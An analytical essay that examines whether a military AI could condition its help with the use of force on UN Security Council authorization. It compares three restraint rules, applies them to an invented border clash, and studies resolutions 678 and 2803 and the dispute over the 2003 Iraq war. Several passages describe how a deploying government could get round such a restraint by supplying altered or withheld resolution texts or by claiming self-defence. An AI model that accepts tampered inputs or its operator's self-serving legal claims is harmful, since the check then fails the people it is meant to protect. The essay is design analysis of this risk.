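# Security Council authorization as a test for whether an AI may assist in the use of force

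## The Charter's rules on force and three ways to tie an AI to the Security Council

The UN Security Council, a body of fifteen states, can permit some states to use military force against others under the 1945 UN Charter. Armed forces are giving a growing share of their work to artificial intelligence, from sorting intelligence reports to recommending targets. This raises the design question of whether a state's AI system should rely on Security Council resolutions, rather than its own government's word, to decide whether to help with military force.

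The instruction "refuse to help with an unlawful war" is incomplete unless someone tells the AI which wars are unlawful. If the deploying government (the state that operates the system and gives it orders) decides, it will call its own wars lawful, and the instruction will fail in exactly the cases that matter. Governments rarely announce that they are starting an illegal war. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it told the Council that a "Free Provisional Government of Kuwait" had invited it in, and an AI that trusted the Iraqi government would have helped. The Soviet Union also claimed to have been invited into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. These cases appear in Graham (2024), in *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law*, a restatement of the law that a group of international lawyers drafted over six years.

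Here, a restraint is a built-in condition under which an AI system declines to help with a military operation. Its reference point is the outside fact or decision that the AI consults to determine whether the condition holds. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a young field called "legal alignment", which studies whether AI agents should obey the law and why. A restraint that uses the Security Council as its reference point is a narrow case of that idea, limited to one area of law and one body to consult.

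### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes.

"Force" has no agreed definition. Graham's minimum definition is coercive conduct with destructive physical consequences. The Charter's ban on force does not cover economic pressure, however painful, or a spy plane's overflight on its own, but it can cover a missile that misses. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that a state breaks the ban when it equips and trains rebels in another country. The experts behind the manual agreed that some incidents are too small to count, but could not agree on how small. Any AI with a restraint on force faces this problem, because it must first recognise that a request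 involves force.

Chapter VII of the Charter contains the exception for Council action. Under Article 39, the Council determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It can then impose measures without armed force, such as sanctions, under Article 41. If it considers those inadequate, it can use air, sea or land forces under Article 42. In 1945, the drafters expected states to place troops at the Council's disposal through special agreements, but no state ever concluded one. The Council therefore permits willing states to use their own forces. Graham counts about 170 such decisions since 1990, many of them renewals of earlier ones.

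An authorization is a Council decision that permits named states or forces to use force for a stated purpose. Its mandate is the purpose, area, duration and limits it sets.

The Charter's other exception is self-defence: Article 51 preserves a state's right to use force against an armed attack without asking the Council first.

### Who votes, and how many votes it takes

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit on the Council permanently. The General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN members, elects the other ten by a two-thirds majority for two-year terms. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, Africa has three of the elected seats, Eastern Europe has one, and the Asia-Pacific, Latin American and Caribbean, and Western European groups have two each.

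Mishra's *Security Council* lists the elected members for 2026 as Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. UN Geneva (2026) reports that Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia leave at the end of the year. Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago and Zimbabwe replace them on 1 January 2027, according to PassBlue's *Five New Countries Elected to the UN Security Council’s 2027-28 Term* (2026). An AI that consults the Council is therefore relying on a body that replaces a third of its members every January. A draft resolution that fails with eight votes in December could pass with nine in January, even if the situation it addresses has not changed.

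A Security Council resolution on anything other than procedure needs at least nine votes in favour. A veto is a permanent member's negative vote that defeats a substantive draft which has those nine votes. An abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto. Even when all five permanent members support a draft, they need four elected members to vote with them, and any seven members can block a draft by abstaining.

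Graham stresses that the Council is a political organ made up of states, with no duty to take up a crisis or give reasons for its decisions. This seriously limits the design, because the Council is not a court. Its decisions show that enough governments agreed on something, which is different from a finding that a war is lawful or unlawful. The Council's silence is even harder to interpret, since its members may have thought the operation lawful, thought it unlawful but protected a friendly government, or never seen a draft resolution.

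### Starting a war and fighting one

International lawyers distinguish two bodies of law on war. The law on resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may use force. The law on conduct in war, called *jus in bello* or international humanitarian law, governs how soldiers fight, including whom they may target and with which weapons. A state can comply with one and violate the other, for example by starting an illegal war but taking care to spare civilians. The question of Security Council authorization concerns only the law on resort to force.

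Most work on military AI concerns how wars are fought. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) criticize this preoccupation with autonomous weapons and targeting software and call for attention to AI "in the war-room", where leaders decide whether to fight.

The best-looking evidence that AI models can refuse unlawful military requests also concerns how force is used rather than whether using it is lawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) relies on an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight language models 322 prompts that sought help with violations of humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused over 98%, though *The Law-Following AI Framework* warns that the refusals might not survive long conversations, hostile users or highly autonomous use. Even a model that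 refused all 322 prompts could still help plan an invasion if asked for a route that avoids every school and hospital, because nothing in that request violates humanitarian law.

### What a restraint could govern, and when

Erskine and Miller describe two ways for AI to enter decisions on the resort to force. In automated self-defence, a machine responds to an attack without waiting for a person, for instance in a clash between undersea drones or after a cyber attack. In decision support, the machine supplies predictions and recommendations, and people decide. AI companies already supply models to defence agencies for decision support. A restraint could therefore cover much more than firing weapons, and the right time to check for authorization depends on the task.

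Planning is the difficult case because general staffs draw up plans for wars that never happen and for missions they hope the Council will soon approve. If the AI checks for an authorization before it will plan anything, a state cannot use it to prepare for a mandate the state is seeking. But if the AI checks only later, it may do months of useful work for an invasion and object just before the invasion begins.

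An AI that helps with targeting has a concrete operation to assess, so it can compare a proposed target with the purpose and area of a mandate. In logistics it has much less information, because the same fuel and spare parts can supply an exercise or an attack, and a scheduling system may not have the data to distinguish them. In cyber operations the AI must first decide whether the act is force at all. Under Graham's minimum definition, wrecking a power station plausibly counts as force, but copying files does not.

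Weapons release is the clearest moment for a check, but it gives the AI the least leverage, because by then the troops are in position and a human crew may be able to fire without it. A check at that point can also come too late legally, because Article 2(4) bans threats of force as well as its use. A government that declares itself ready to launch an unlawful invasion may have broken the rule before anybody fires.

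*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system that could be adapted to check for Security Council authorization. It records who authorized an engagement and under which legal instrument, and an "interlock" blocks any engagement outside the mission plan. The commander and the legal officer still judge whether a particular attack is lawful. For a Council-based restraint, the mission plan would have to name a resolution, and the interlock would compare each engagement with the mandate. Somebody would also have to repeat the check whenever the Council acts or a mandate expires, because an operation authorized in March may no longer be authorized in October.

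### The three rules

The three conditions below are different ways to apply "consult the Council". They are constructed for analysis and do not quote any government's or company's policy. Each applies only once the AI has recognised that a request would assist the use of force against another state or on its territory.

| Rule | Input: what the AI must establish | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization-only | Does a Council resolution in force authorize this use of force? | If yes, help. If no, decline. |
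| Authorization-or-self-defence | Does a Council resolution in force authorize it? If not, is it self-defence under Article 51? | If yes to either, help. If no to both, decline. |
| Condemnation | Has the Council condemned the operation or demanded that it stop? | If yes, decline. If no, help. |

Three rules could tie an AI's help to the Security Council. Under the authorization-only rule, the AI helps only if the Council has authorized the force. Under the authorization-or-self-defence rule, it also helps if the force is self-defence. Under the condemnation rule, it helps unless the Council has condemned the operation or demanded that it stop. In practice, the rules differ mostly when the Council has done nothing. The AI then declines under the first rule, helps under the second only if the force is self-defence, and helps under the third.

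The inputs also differ in how easily an AI can find them. Resolutions are public documents, so an AI can look up *A* and *C*, at least in principle, but no one certifies *S*. As Graham explains, a state may decide for itself that it has suffered an armed attack and respond without endorsement from the Council or anyone else. The Council may examine the claim later. So under the authorization-or-self-defence rule, the AI must either judge the facts itself or accept its government's account of them, which would again let the government approve its own use of force.

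All three rules also omit some uses of force that Graham lists as lawful, including the rescue of nationals abroad and force that a state uses on another's territory with that state's consent, for instance against insurgents whom the local government cannot defeat alone. An AI under the authorization-only rule would decline to help with an invited operation unless the Council had also authorized it. An AI under the authorization-or-self-defence rule would decline unless the Council had authorized the operation or the facts supported self-defence. A designer could add "or the territorial state consents" as another condition. But Iraq claimed consent in Kuwait, as the Soviet Union did in Budapest and Prague, so the extra condition would need its own way to tell a real government's free invitation from a puppet's.

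### One border incident under all three rules

Orland and Keld are invented states separated by a river. Neither is a permanent member of the Council. One night artillery shells hit an Orland border post and kill eleven soldiers. Orland blames Keld's army, and Keld blames a militia that it claims not to control. Orland's general staff uses an AI to plan fire missions, select targets and schedule supplies. Over the next six weeks the staff asks it for help five times.

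| Orland's request | What the Council has done | Authorization-only | Authorization-or-self-defence | Condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 2: fire on the guns that are still shelling the post | Nothing | Decline | Help, if the AI accepts that Keld's army is attacking | Help |
| Day 4: with the guns quiet, seize a "buffer zone" 20 km deep inside Keld | Met twice, adopted nothing | Decline | Probably decline | Help |
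| Day 9: fire on Keld's guns, which are now shelling a town in Orland | Demanded, in a non-binding resolution, that both sides cease fire | Decline | Help | Decline |
| Day 40: clear artillery from a strip 10 km deep inside Keld | Authorized Orland and three neighbours to do this for six months | Help | Help | Help |
| Day 41: bomb an ammunition depot 60 km inside Keld | Nothing beyond the day 40 mandate | Decline | Decline, unless a new attack makes the strike necessary | Help |

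At hour 2, the authorization-only rule gives a result that few governments would tolerate. Soldiers are under fire, and the law plainly allows them to fire back if Keld is attacking, but the AI declines to help because the Council has not met yet. Under the condemnation rule, the AI helps without needing to know who fired. The weakness of that rule appears on day 4, when the AI helps because the Council has adopted nothing, even though the shelling has stopped and Orland's request looks a lot like a land grab.

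The day 4 row includes "probably" because customary law requires force used in self-defence to be necessary and proportionate, and an occupation after the shelling has stopped is hard to justify on those terms. Orland's lawyers would reply that another salvo is coming. An AI that takes its government's word would accept the reply and help plan the occupation. Suppose the cabinet drops the idea anyway, and Orland is still on its own side of the river when the shelling resumes.

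On Day 9 the AI declines under the condemnation rule but helps under the authorization-or-self-defence rule, although the condemnation rule might be expected to be the loosest of the three throughout. This happens because a non-binding call for a ceasefire leaves the right of self-defence intact, whereas a binding ceasefire order under Chapter VII suspends it. There is a real precedent in Resolution 1234 of April 1999, in which the Council demanded "an immediate halt to the hostilities" and also recalled the right of self-defence. Graham treats it as a recommendation. A designer could repair the condemnation rule by counting only demands that single out the deploying government. But the Council usually prefers to call for a ceasefire without deciding who is at fault, so the repaired rule would seldom make the AI decline.

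All three rules lead to the same result only on the fortieth day. The depot lies outside the area the Council set, so under the authorization-only rule the AI has to check the mandate's terms as well as confirm that a mandate exists.

Two changes to the story alter the results. If Orland is a permanent member, it can veto any draft under Chapter VII that condemns its own operation, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only on certain decisions about peaceful settlement. If the Council can condemn the operation only through such a draft, the condemnation rule will never stop Orland's AI.

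If Keld's general staff had the same AI, the authorization-only rule would keep both sides' AIs out of the fighting until day 40, including the attacker's. Under the authorization-or-self-defence rule, both AIs would help if each accepted its own government's account, because both governments claim to be defending themselves. To reach different answers, the AIs would have to work out for themselves who fired on the border post.

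## How to tell whether a resolution authorizes force

When the Security Council permits a war, it usually "authorizes" certain states to use "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures", and avoids the word "force". Diplomats understand that this includes bombing. Graham calls the phrase a euphemism. Under either of the rules that depend on an authorization, the AI has to recognise that this wording permits force. It also has to work out who may use force, for what purpose, where and until when.

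### The parts of an authorization

The usual model for a resolution authorizing force is resolution 678, which the UN Security Council (1990) adopted on 29 November 1990, almost four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Council's voting record shows twelve votes in favour, two against (Cuba and Yemen) and one abstention (China). Like other resolutions, resolution 678 has a preamble, which gives the background, and numbered operative paragraphs, in which the Council acts.

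| Part | What to look for | Resolution 678 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding under Article 39 | A threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression | None of its own; it reaffirms resolution 660, which found a breach |
| Legal basis | "Acting under Chapter VII" | Yes, at the end of the preamble |
| Operative verb | "Authorizes", sometimes "decides" | "Authorizes", in paragraph 2 |
| Permission | "All necessary means" or "measures" | "All necessary means" |
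| Who | States, a coalition, a regional organisation or a UN mission | States "co-operating with the Government of Kuwait" |
| Purpose | The aim that the force must serve | To implement resolution 660 and later ones, and to restore peace and security |
| Where | A country, a zone or a sea area | "In the area", with no boundary |
| When | A start, an end and any conditions | After 15 January 1991 if Iraq has not complied; no end date |

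Resolution 678, the best-known authorization of force, does not itself find a breach of the peace. The Council had made that finding in resolution 660, on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and did not repeat it when it authorized force that November. An AI that read resolution 678 alone and required it to contain every element of an authorization would reject it, so the AI has to follow the references to earlier resolutions.

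The Council's choice of Article 39 label matters very little, because all three labels allow the same measures. According to Graham, the Council consistently avoids finding an "act of aggression", reserves "breach of the peace" for exceptional cases such as Korea and Kuwait, and otherwise finds a "threat to the peace", even when fighting has already started.

The permission in resolution 678 names no country except Kuwait, so an AI working for a coalition government would have had to establish that its government was "co-operating" with Kuwait's. That was easy in 1991, because Kuwait's exiled government could confirm it. In the same resolution, the Council asked all states to give "appropriate support", which matters to an AI that schedules supplies for a government with no troops in the fight. Other resolutions set conditions that take more checking. In resolution 1973 on Libya, the Council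 authorized only states that had notified the UN Secretary-General, so an AI would have needed to find the notification.

The purpose is the least precise part of an authorization. Graham notes that the Council normally specifies what the force is for, and cites resolution 678 as an exception because of its closing words about restoring "international peace and security in the area". Those words plainly cover driving Iraq out of Kuwait, but they might cover much else too. Because the resolution also had no end date, the United States and Britain could claim in 2003 that its authorization had revived.

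The date in paragraph 2, 15 January 1991, was Iraq's last day to comply, so the permission to use force took effect once that day had passed. A program that treats the date as an expiry would mark the authorization as ended just when it began.

### Wording that falls short

In paragraph 1 of Resolution 678, the Council demanded that Iraq comply with the earlier resolutions, and in paragraph 2 it authorized other states to act if Iraq did not. The demand alone would not have authorized other states to enforce it. A condemnation or a finding under Article 39 does not authorize force by itself either. The Council has to authorize force expressly, as Graham puts it, whether in the same resolution or in a later one.

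"Urges" and "calls upon" normally signal an appeal, even in a resolution under Chapter VII. *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by the independent organisation Security Council Report, gives the example of resolution 1782 of 2007, in which the Council acted under Chapter VII but merely urged the parties in Ivory Coast to cooperate with its sanctions investigators. The study also describes resolution 1679 of 2006, in which the Council invoked Chapter VII to make requests of the UN's own Secretary-General. Those requests didn't require Chapter VII, but the Council wanted to put pressure on Sudan, which was resisting a UN peacekeeping force.

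Sanctions fall under Article 41 and do not authorize force. In several resolutions on Iran and North Korea between 2006 and 2008, the Council cited Article 41 by number so that nobody could later claim it had authorized an attack. According to Security Council Report, Russia and China pushed for this clarity in some of these cases. An AI should treat a reference to Article 41 alone as strong evidence against authorization, although a resolution can impose sanctions in one paragraph and authorize force in another.

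A paragraph that affirms the right of self-defence gives no additional permission to use force, because the right exists without the Council. The Council affirmed this right in the preamble of resolution 661 in August 1990, where it referred to an armed attack by Iraq against Kuwait. An AI should ignore that statement under the authorization-only rule, but it is useful evidence under the authorization-or-self-defence rule, because a claim of self-defence requires an armed attack.

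Some documents can be ruled out by type, whatever their wording. Security Council Report observes that the Council does not use presidential or press statements for binding decisions. The General Assembly can only recommend measures in matters of peace and security, however large the majority.

A program trained on the Council's modern wording would miss some older authorizations. In resolution 83 of 1950, the Council "recommended" that members help South Korea repel the North's attack, without mentioning Chapter VII. In resolution 221 of 1966, it "called upon" Britain to stop tankers carrying oil for the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, "by the use of force if necessary". Security Council Report counts both as authorizations. Graham dates the standard formula to about 1990 and stresses that the Council uses it out of habit, not because of any formal requirement.

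### Resolution 2803 and the missing line

On 17 November 2025, the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Russia abstaining, to endorse President Trump's plan to end the war in Gaza (United Nations, 2025). Under the plan, a new body called the Board of Peace oversees Gaza during a transition, and an International Stabilization Force provides security.

Most parts of an authorization are easy to find in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803 (2025)*. In paragraph 7, the Council "authorizes" the Board and states working with it to set up the force and "to use all necessary measures to carry out its mandate". The area is Gaza. The tasks include demilitarizing the territory, protecting civilians, training police and helping to secure the borders. Under paragraph 8, the authorization runs until 31 December 2027 unless the Council acts again.

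But the resolution omits the line "Acting under Chapter VII" and doesn't mention Chapter VII anywhere else. The Council also determined that the situation "threatens the regional peace and the security of neighboring states", whereas it would normally refer to international peace.

An explainer from the London think tank Chatham House, *What is Security Council Resolution 2803, and what does it mean* (2025), says the drafters deliberately omitted the customary Chapter VII line. It traces the practice to resolution 688 of 1991, on humanitarian aid in northern Iraq. China would have vetoed an operation there under Chapter VII, so the sponsors removed the line and kept the rest of the text. Since then, diplomats have tended to read a missing line as a sign that the Council is not using its Chapter VII powers. In 2025, a country in the region apparently did not want clear Chapter VII action next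 door, so the drafters kept the text vague.

Chatham House still concludes that the Council authorized force, because the Charter does not require the formula and "all necessary measures" would be pointless if the Council were acting under some other power. *The Security Council as Architect*, an analysis from the American Society of International Law, also treats the force as authorized under Chapter VII. The Nation, an American magazine, takes the opposite view and regards the missing reference as a key component. The law site Just Security finds that the force's mandate "raises some doubt as to the resolution's legal basis".

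Chatham House has the better argument. If an authorization needed an express reference to Chapter VII, the 1950 authorization for Korea would fail too. Resolution 2803 also gives express permission, as Graham requires, so only the legal basis has to be inferred. Consent cannot easily supply that basis, because the Palestinian Authority welcomed the other Arab and Islamic states' support for the resolution but carefully avoided inviting the force in. Still, at least one government seems to have bargained to leave out the reference to Chapter VII, presumably so that it could deny what the rest of the text implies. An AI would help the force if it read the whole text as Chatham House does, but not if it required every formal part.

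The permission does not extend to everyone fighting in Gaza. Under the resolution, the Israeli army will coordinate with the force and withdraw in stages from all but a security perimeter. An AI used by that army could not rely on paragraph 7 to justify an Israeli air strike. According to a separate analysis at Just Security, neither consent nor a Chapter VII authorization can clearly be established for Israel's interventions. An AI also should not treat sentences from the annex, which reproduces Trump's plan, as authorization. The Council welcomed the plan but did not declare it an integral part of the resolution, as Chatham House says it normally would.

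The last item on the force's list of tasks is a bigger problem, because it covers "such additional tasks as may be necessary" to support the plan. The force operates under the Board's "strategic guidance", and the Board only has to send the Council a written report every six months. *A Veto You Can't See* (2026), a commentary on the legal news site JURIST, points out that the Council did not create the Board, does not staff it and cannot review its work. It adds that Trump personally chairs the Board for an indefinite term.

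Suppose the United States deploys an AI, and the AI consults the Council's resolution to learn whether a new task in Gaza falls within the mandate. The text directs it to the Board, whose chairman is the American president. Although the AI sought permission from an outside body, it would be relying on something very close to its own government's word.

### How lawyers read a resolution

Lawyers usually begin with the rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter gives words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Brandl examined how different interpreters apply this rule to Council resolutions and found that their methods and conclusions differ.

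The most authoritative guidance comes from the International Court of Justice (2010), in its advisory opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence. The General Assembly had asked whether the declaration was lawful, so the Court had to decide whether resolution 1244, which placed Kosovo under UN administration in 1999, prohibited it. The Court accepted the rules for interpreting treaties as guidance but said they fit only in part. Unlike a treaty, which is agreed among the states that sign it, a resolution is adopted by a single body's vote and can bind states that had no say in the wording. Interpreters may therefore also need to examine what members said when they adopted the text, other resolutions on the same issue, and the later conduct of UN bodies and the states affected.

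The Court then compared resolution 1244 with a resolution on Cyprus that the Council had adopted in the same month. The Cyprus resolution set out requirements for a final settlement there, including a single sovereignty, while resolution 1244 contained nothing comparable for Kosovo. The Court took this as a sign that the Council had left Kosovo's final status open, and it concluded that resolution 1244 did not bar the declaration.

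The same method is inconclusive for the Gaza resolution. The Council left out "Acting under Chapter VII", which it has used in other resolutions, but included "all necessary measures", which it has left out when creating other missions. The comparison shows that both choices mattered to somebody, but not which should prevail.

In his article *The Interpretation of Security Council Resolutions* (1998), Michael Wood, a former chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, warned against relying too heavily on such details. Non-lawyers often draft resolutions in a hurry and under political pressure, and they may choose ambiguous wording to win votes. Small differences in wording can therefore mean less than they would in a statute. This is a problem for an AI that works by matching text, because it detects those differences even when they mean little.

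An AI could read every published record of the Council, including its debates, and still not know why a line was removed from a draft resolution. Members negotiate mostly in private and then give prepared speeches in public, each explaining the resolution in the way that suits it. Even Chatham House's quite detailed account of the Gaza negotiations does not name the country that objected to Chapter VII.

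### Who decides when members disagree

The Security Council is primarily responsible for interpreting its own resolutions. The International Court of Justice acknowledged this in its Kosovo opinion, while noting that the Court has also often had to interpret decisions of the UN's political bodies. If a resolution is unclear, the Council can adopt another to explain it. But a permanent member that benefits from the ambiguity can veto the explanation, leaving in place a doubtful claim that force is already authorized.

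The Court can act only on a request from an authorized UN body or in a case between states that accept its jurisdiction. It is also slow by military standards. The General Assembly asked for an opinion on Kosovo in October 2008 and received it in July 2010. Graham adds that the Court has never settled whether it can review the merits of Council resolutions.

Each government acts on its own reading of a resolution. An AI that defers to the deploying government's lawyers therefore gives up most of the independence that the Council was meant to provide, but one that insists on its own reading becomes a legal interpreter that no state appointed, on a question about which competent lawyers disagree. Security Council Report calls interpreting these texts "a complex art", which suggests that the test would be hard to reduce to a lookup.

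### A procedure an AI could follow

The steps below were devised for this analysis and apply to the two rules under which the AI looks for an authorization. The condemnation rule would require a different search.

| Step | Question | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is this the genuine text of a resolution that the Council adopted? | Text matching, if the source is trustworthy |
| 2 | Is it still in force? | Text matching for end dates and renewals; legal judgment if a later resolution may have replaced it without saying so |
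| 3 | Does an operative paragraph authorize "all necessary means" or "measures"? | Text matching; legal judgment for any other wording |
| 4 | Is there an Article 39 finding and a reference to Chapter VII, here or in a resolution that it reaffirms? | Text matching; legal judgment if either is missing |
| 5 | Does the permission cover the deploying government? | Text matching if the text names it; otherwise legal judgment |
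| 6 | Have all the conditions come true? | Text matching for deadlines; legal judgment for compliance |
| 7 | Does the requested operation fit the purpose and the area? | Legal judgment |

A clear "no" at any step except step 4 means the resolution does not authorize the operation. A gap at step 4 leaves the question open, as resolution 2803 shows.

A state that has contributed troops to the Gaza force might ask its AI to plan the demolition of a Hamas tunnel. The AI can find the text, the end date and the permission by matching words. It needs legal judgment at step 4, because the resolution doesn't mention Chapter VII. If it accepts Chatham House's reading, the rest is fairly easy, since the Council listed the destruction of "military, terror, and offensive infrastructure" among the force's tasks. If the tunnel runs under the border and the troops also want to blow up the Egyptian end,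 the request fails at step 7, because the Council authorized the force to deploy "in Gaza". A request from the Israeli army, acting on its own, fails at step 5.

The designer also has to decide what the AI does when a judgment step has no clear answer. Declining fits the principle that an authorization must be express, and it gives the deploying government a reason to seek clearer texts from the Council. But the AI would then sometimes refuse to help with an operation that most lawyers accept, possibly including the Gaza force. The AI could instead refer the question to a human lawyer, but the lawyer on hand works for the deploying government. The referral would preserve some independence only if the lawyer answered to somebody else.

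All of this assumes that step 1 works. An AI has access only to the resolutions in its training data and any it can retrieve later. Military systems often run on closed networks, where the operator supplies the text. A government that wants the AI's help could therefore supply an altered resolution or claim that the Council had just adopted a new one.

Copies of a resolution can differ even when no one has deliberately altered them. Paragraph 2 of resolution 678 has "the above-mentioned resolutions" in the UN Digital Library's file, but "the foregoing resolutions" in a UN Security Council text hosted by a London university. The copy on Refworld, the UN refugee agency's document site, listed as the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 678 (1990)* (1990), contains typing errors such as "internationalnd" and "goodwil". The UN Security Council (1990) file for resolution 677 also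 includes the authorizing words of resolution 678, probably because the two shared a printed page, so a program that doesn't separate the two texts could identify the wrong resolution as the one that authorized a war.

These slips don't change the law, but they make it hard to decide how exact a match the AI should require. If it rejects every copy that differs by a word, it will reject genuine resolutions, but if it tolerates small differences, it may accept a copy of resolution 2803 in which somebody has changed the year 2027 to 2029.

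A direct connection to the UN would help the AI check a resolution, and the text of resolution 2803 is already on the UN's website in a form that software can read. But the operator would still have to allow the connection and not tamper with it. If the UN digitally signed every resolution, the AI could detect altered text even on a closed network, but it could not tell whether the operator had withheld a resolution. For that, it would also need a signed, recently dated list of the mandates in force. Without one, an AI with an accurate copy of resolution 2803 would treat the Gaza force as authorized until the end of 2027, even if the Council had ended the mandate a year earlier.

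## When the meaning of a resolution is disputed: Iraq 2003 and Libya 2011

Lawyers disagreed about whether the Security Council's resolutions, read together, authorized the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, even though both sides had the same texts. In Libya in 2011, the Council had clearly authorized force, and the dispute was about how much. An AI that uses Council authorization as its test has to handle both kinds of dispute, usually while working for a government that has already taken a side.

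### The revival argument

The Council never expressly authorized the 2003 invasion. The American and British governments argued that it didn't have to, because the permission it gave in 1990, in resolution 678, had come back to life. Goldsmith (2003), then Britain's attorney general and the government's chief legal adviser, set out this "revival argument" for Parliament in nine numbered sentences, three days before the invasion. Shortened, they run:

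1. In resolution 678 the Council authorized force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area.
2. In resolution 687, the ceasefire resolution of April 1991, the Council ordered Iraq to disarm. It suspended the authorization but did not end it.
3. A material breach of resolution 687 revives the authorization.
4. In resolution 1441, of November 2002, the Council found Iraq in material breach and gave it a final opportunity to comply, which Iraq did not take.
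5. So the authorization of 1990 was in force again.

The claim about resolution 678 depends on its loose wording. openDemocracy's *Was Britain's military action in Iraq legal?* dismisses as absurd the idea that a resolution to expel Iraq from Kuwait also authorized a war to disarm Iraq twelve years later. Defenders of the claim reply that the Council also authorized force to uphold "all relevant resolutions" after resolution 660, which would include the disarmament terms in resolution 687. Taken literally, though, that phrase covers every resolution on Iraq that the Council will ever adopt. It is hard to believe that the states voting in November 1990 meant to authorize force so broadly.

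The claim about suspension is weaker than Goldsmith made it sound. The UN Security Council did not write in *Resolution 687 (1991)* that it was suspending anything. Supporters of revival can point to paragraph 1, where the Council affirmed thirteen earlier resolutions, including 678, except where it expressly changed them. Opponents can point to paragraph 33, which declares a formal ceasefire once Iraq accepts the terms. Iraq accepted, and the Council's president confirmed in a letter of April 1991 that the ceasefire had taken effect. In paragraph 34 the Council also reserved to itself, and not to individual states, "such further steps as may be required" to implement the resolution.

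Resolution 686, adopted a month before 687, also supports the opponents. In it, the Council stated that the permission in 678 would "remain valid" while Iraq carried out the preliminary terms for ending the war. The Council included no such statement in 687, which suggests that it knew how to keep the permission in force and chose not to. The International Court of Justice made the same sort of comparison in its Kosovo opinion.

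An AI that searched resolution 687 for the usual formula, "all necessary measures", would find it in paragraph 4. But those measures are for protecting the border between Iraq and Kuwait, and the Council commits to taking them itself.

Britain and the United States also disagreed about who may declare a breach. Britain held that only the Council could, because the Council had set the ceasefire's conditions. The United States held that a breach is an objective fact that any member state may assess for itself. Goldsmith wrote in *The Attorney-General's advice of 7 March*, a confidential opinion of 2003, that he knew of no other state that shared the American view. That view would also leave an AI that consults the Council relying on its own government's word that a breach had occurred.

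The British version of the revival argument had some precedent. Carl-August Fleischhauer, the UN's chief lawyer, had accepted the argument in 1992, provided that the Council itself found the breach. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in January 1993 after two statements by the Council's president condemning Iraqi violations, and again in December 1998 after a series of resolutions. The 1993 precedent is awkward for an AI, because a program that ruled out all presidential statements would have declined to help even if it had accepted the rest of the revival argument.

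### What the Council decided in resolution 1441

All fifteen Council members voted for resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002. *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (United Nations, 2002) contains the full text, and the dispute concerns five of its paragraphs. In paragraph 1 the Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach". In paragraph 2 it gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply", with tougher inspections. Under paragraph 4, false declarations and failure to cooperate would be a further material breach, to be reported to the Council "for assessment". Under paragraph 12 the Council would then meet "to consider the situation". In paragraph 13 it recalled its repeated warnings of "serious consequences".

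Goldsmith took "serious consequences" to mean force, because the Council had used the phrase that way before. Perhaps it had, but a warning of force doesn't settle who may use it, or whether they must ask the Council first. Paragraph 13 of Resolution 1441 "recalls" the Council's earlier warnings and doesn't use the word "authorizes".

The harder problem is what the promised meeting had to do. On the American reading, the Council had found the breach in advance, and the members only had to discuss it before the war could start. On the other reading, the Council had to decide what to do next. A post on the legal blog Head of Legal defends the American reading because the text provides for further consideration but not for a further decision. France and Russia had proposed an express requirement for a decision, and the sponsors had refused. But the Americans had also dropped their opening request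 that the Council authorize "all necessary means" in advance, so both sides can cite the drafting history.

The speeches after the vote don't resolve the dispute. In the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002), the American ambassador said the text contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", and that a further breach would return to the Council for discussion. He added that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution did not stop any state from enforcing UN resolutions itself. The British ambassador also promised a discussion. France expected the Council to assess the seriousness of any violation and draw conclusions. Mexico wanted "prior explicit authorization" for any use of force, and Ireland said any next step was for the Council to decide. Colombia said this was not a resolution to authorize force. Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, conceded that the wording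 was "not ideal" and warned against unilateral interpretation.

A program that counted speeches would find more in favor of a further decision than against one. But Goldsmith thought the speeches were inconclusive, because many delegations welcomed the lack of "automaticity" without explaining what they meant by it. Some may have meant that the resolution could never justify force, and others only that it did not justify force immediately.

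The principle that an authorization must be express seems to favour the opponents of revival, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A supporter can answer that the express words are in resolution 678 and that the Council only had to revive them. The opponents' best point, which Goldsmith himself recorded, is that on the American reading the Council must meet and its members must discuss the situation in good faith, yet the war may go ahead even if an overwhelming majority of them oppose it. It would be odd for fifteen states to negotiate for seven weeks over a meeting with no legal effect. The reading that requires a further decision is therefore better, but not so clearly better that everyone who rejected it was arguing in bad faith.

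### How the British reading changed

At first, Goldsmith did not think the war would be legal. In mid-January 2003 he told Tony Blair, the prime minister, that Britain would need a further resolution. He then heard about the negotiations from the British ambassador to the UN and travelled to Washington to hear the American account.

Goldsmith had reached a middle position by 7 March, when he sent Blair his written advice. Most of its thirty-six paragraphs contain a doubt. He wrote that the language of Resolution 1441 left the position "unclear" and that the "safest legal course" was to secure another resolution. He accepted that there was "a reasonable case" that 1441 revived the earlier authorization to use force without one, but warned that a court "might well conclude" the opposite. The case would also need hard evidence that Iraq was failing to cooperate. He rejected the idea that Britain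 could ignore an "unreasonable" veto. He also admitted that the evidence for what France had understood came mostly from American officials, plus a couple of telegrams, because the negotiators had met in private and kept no agreed record.

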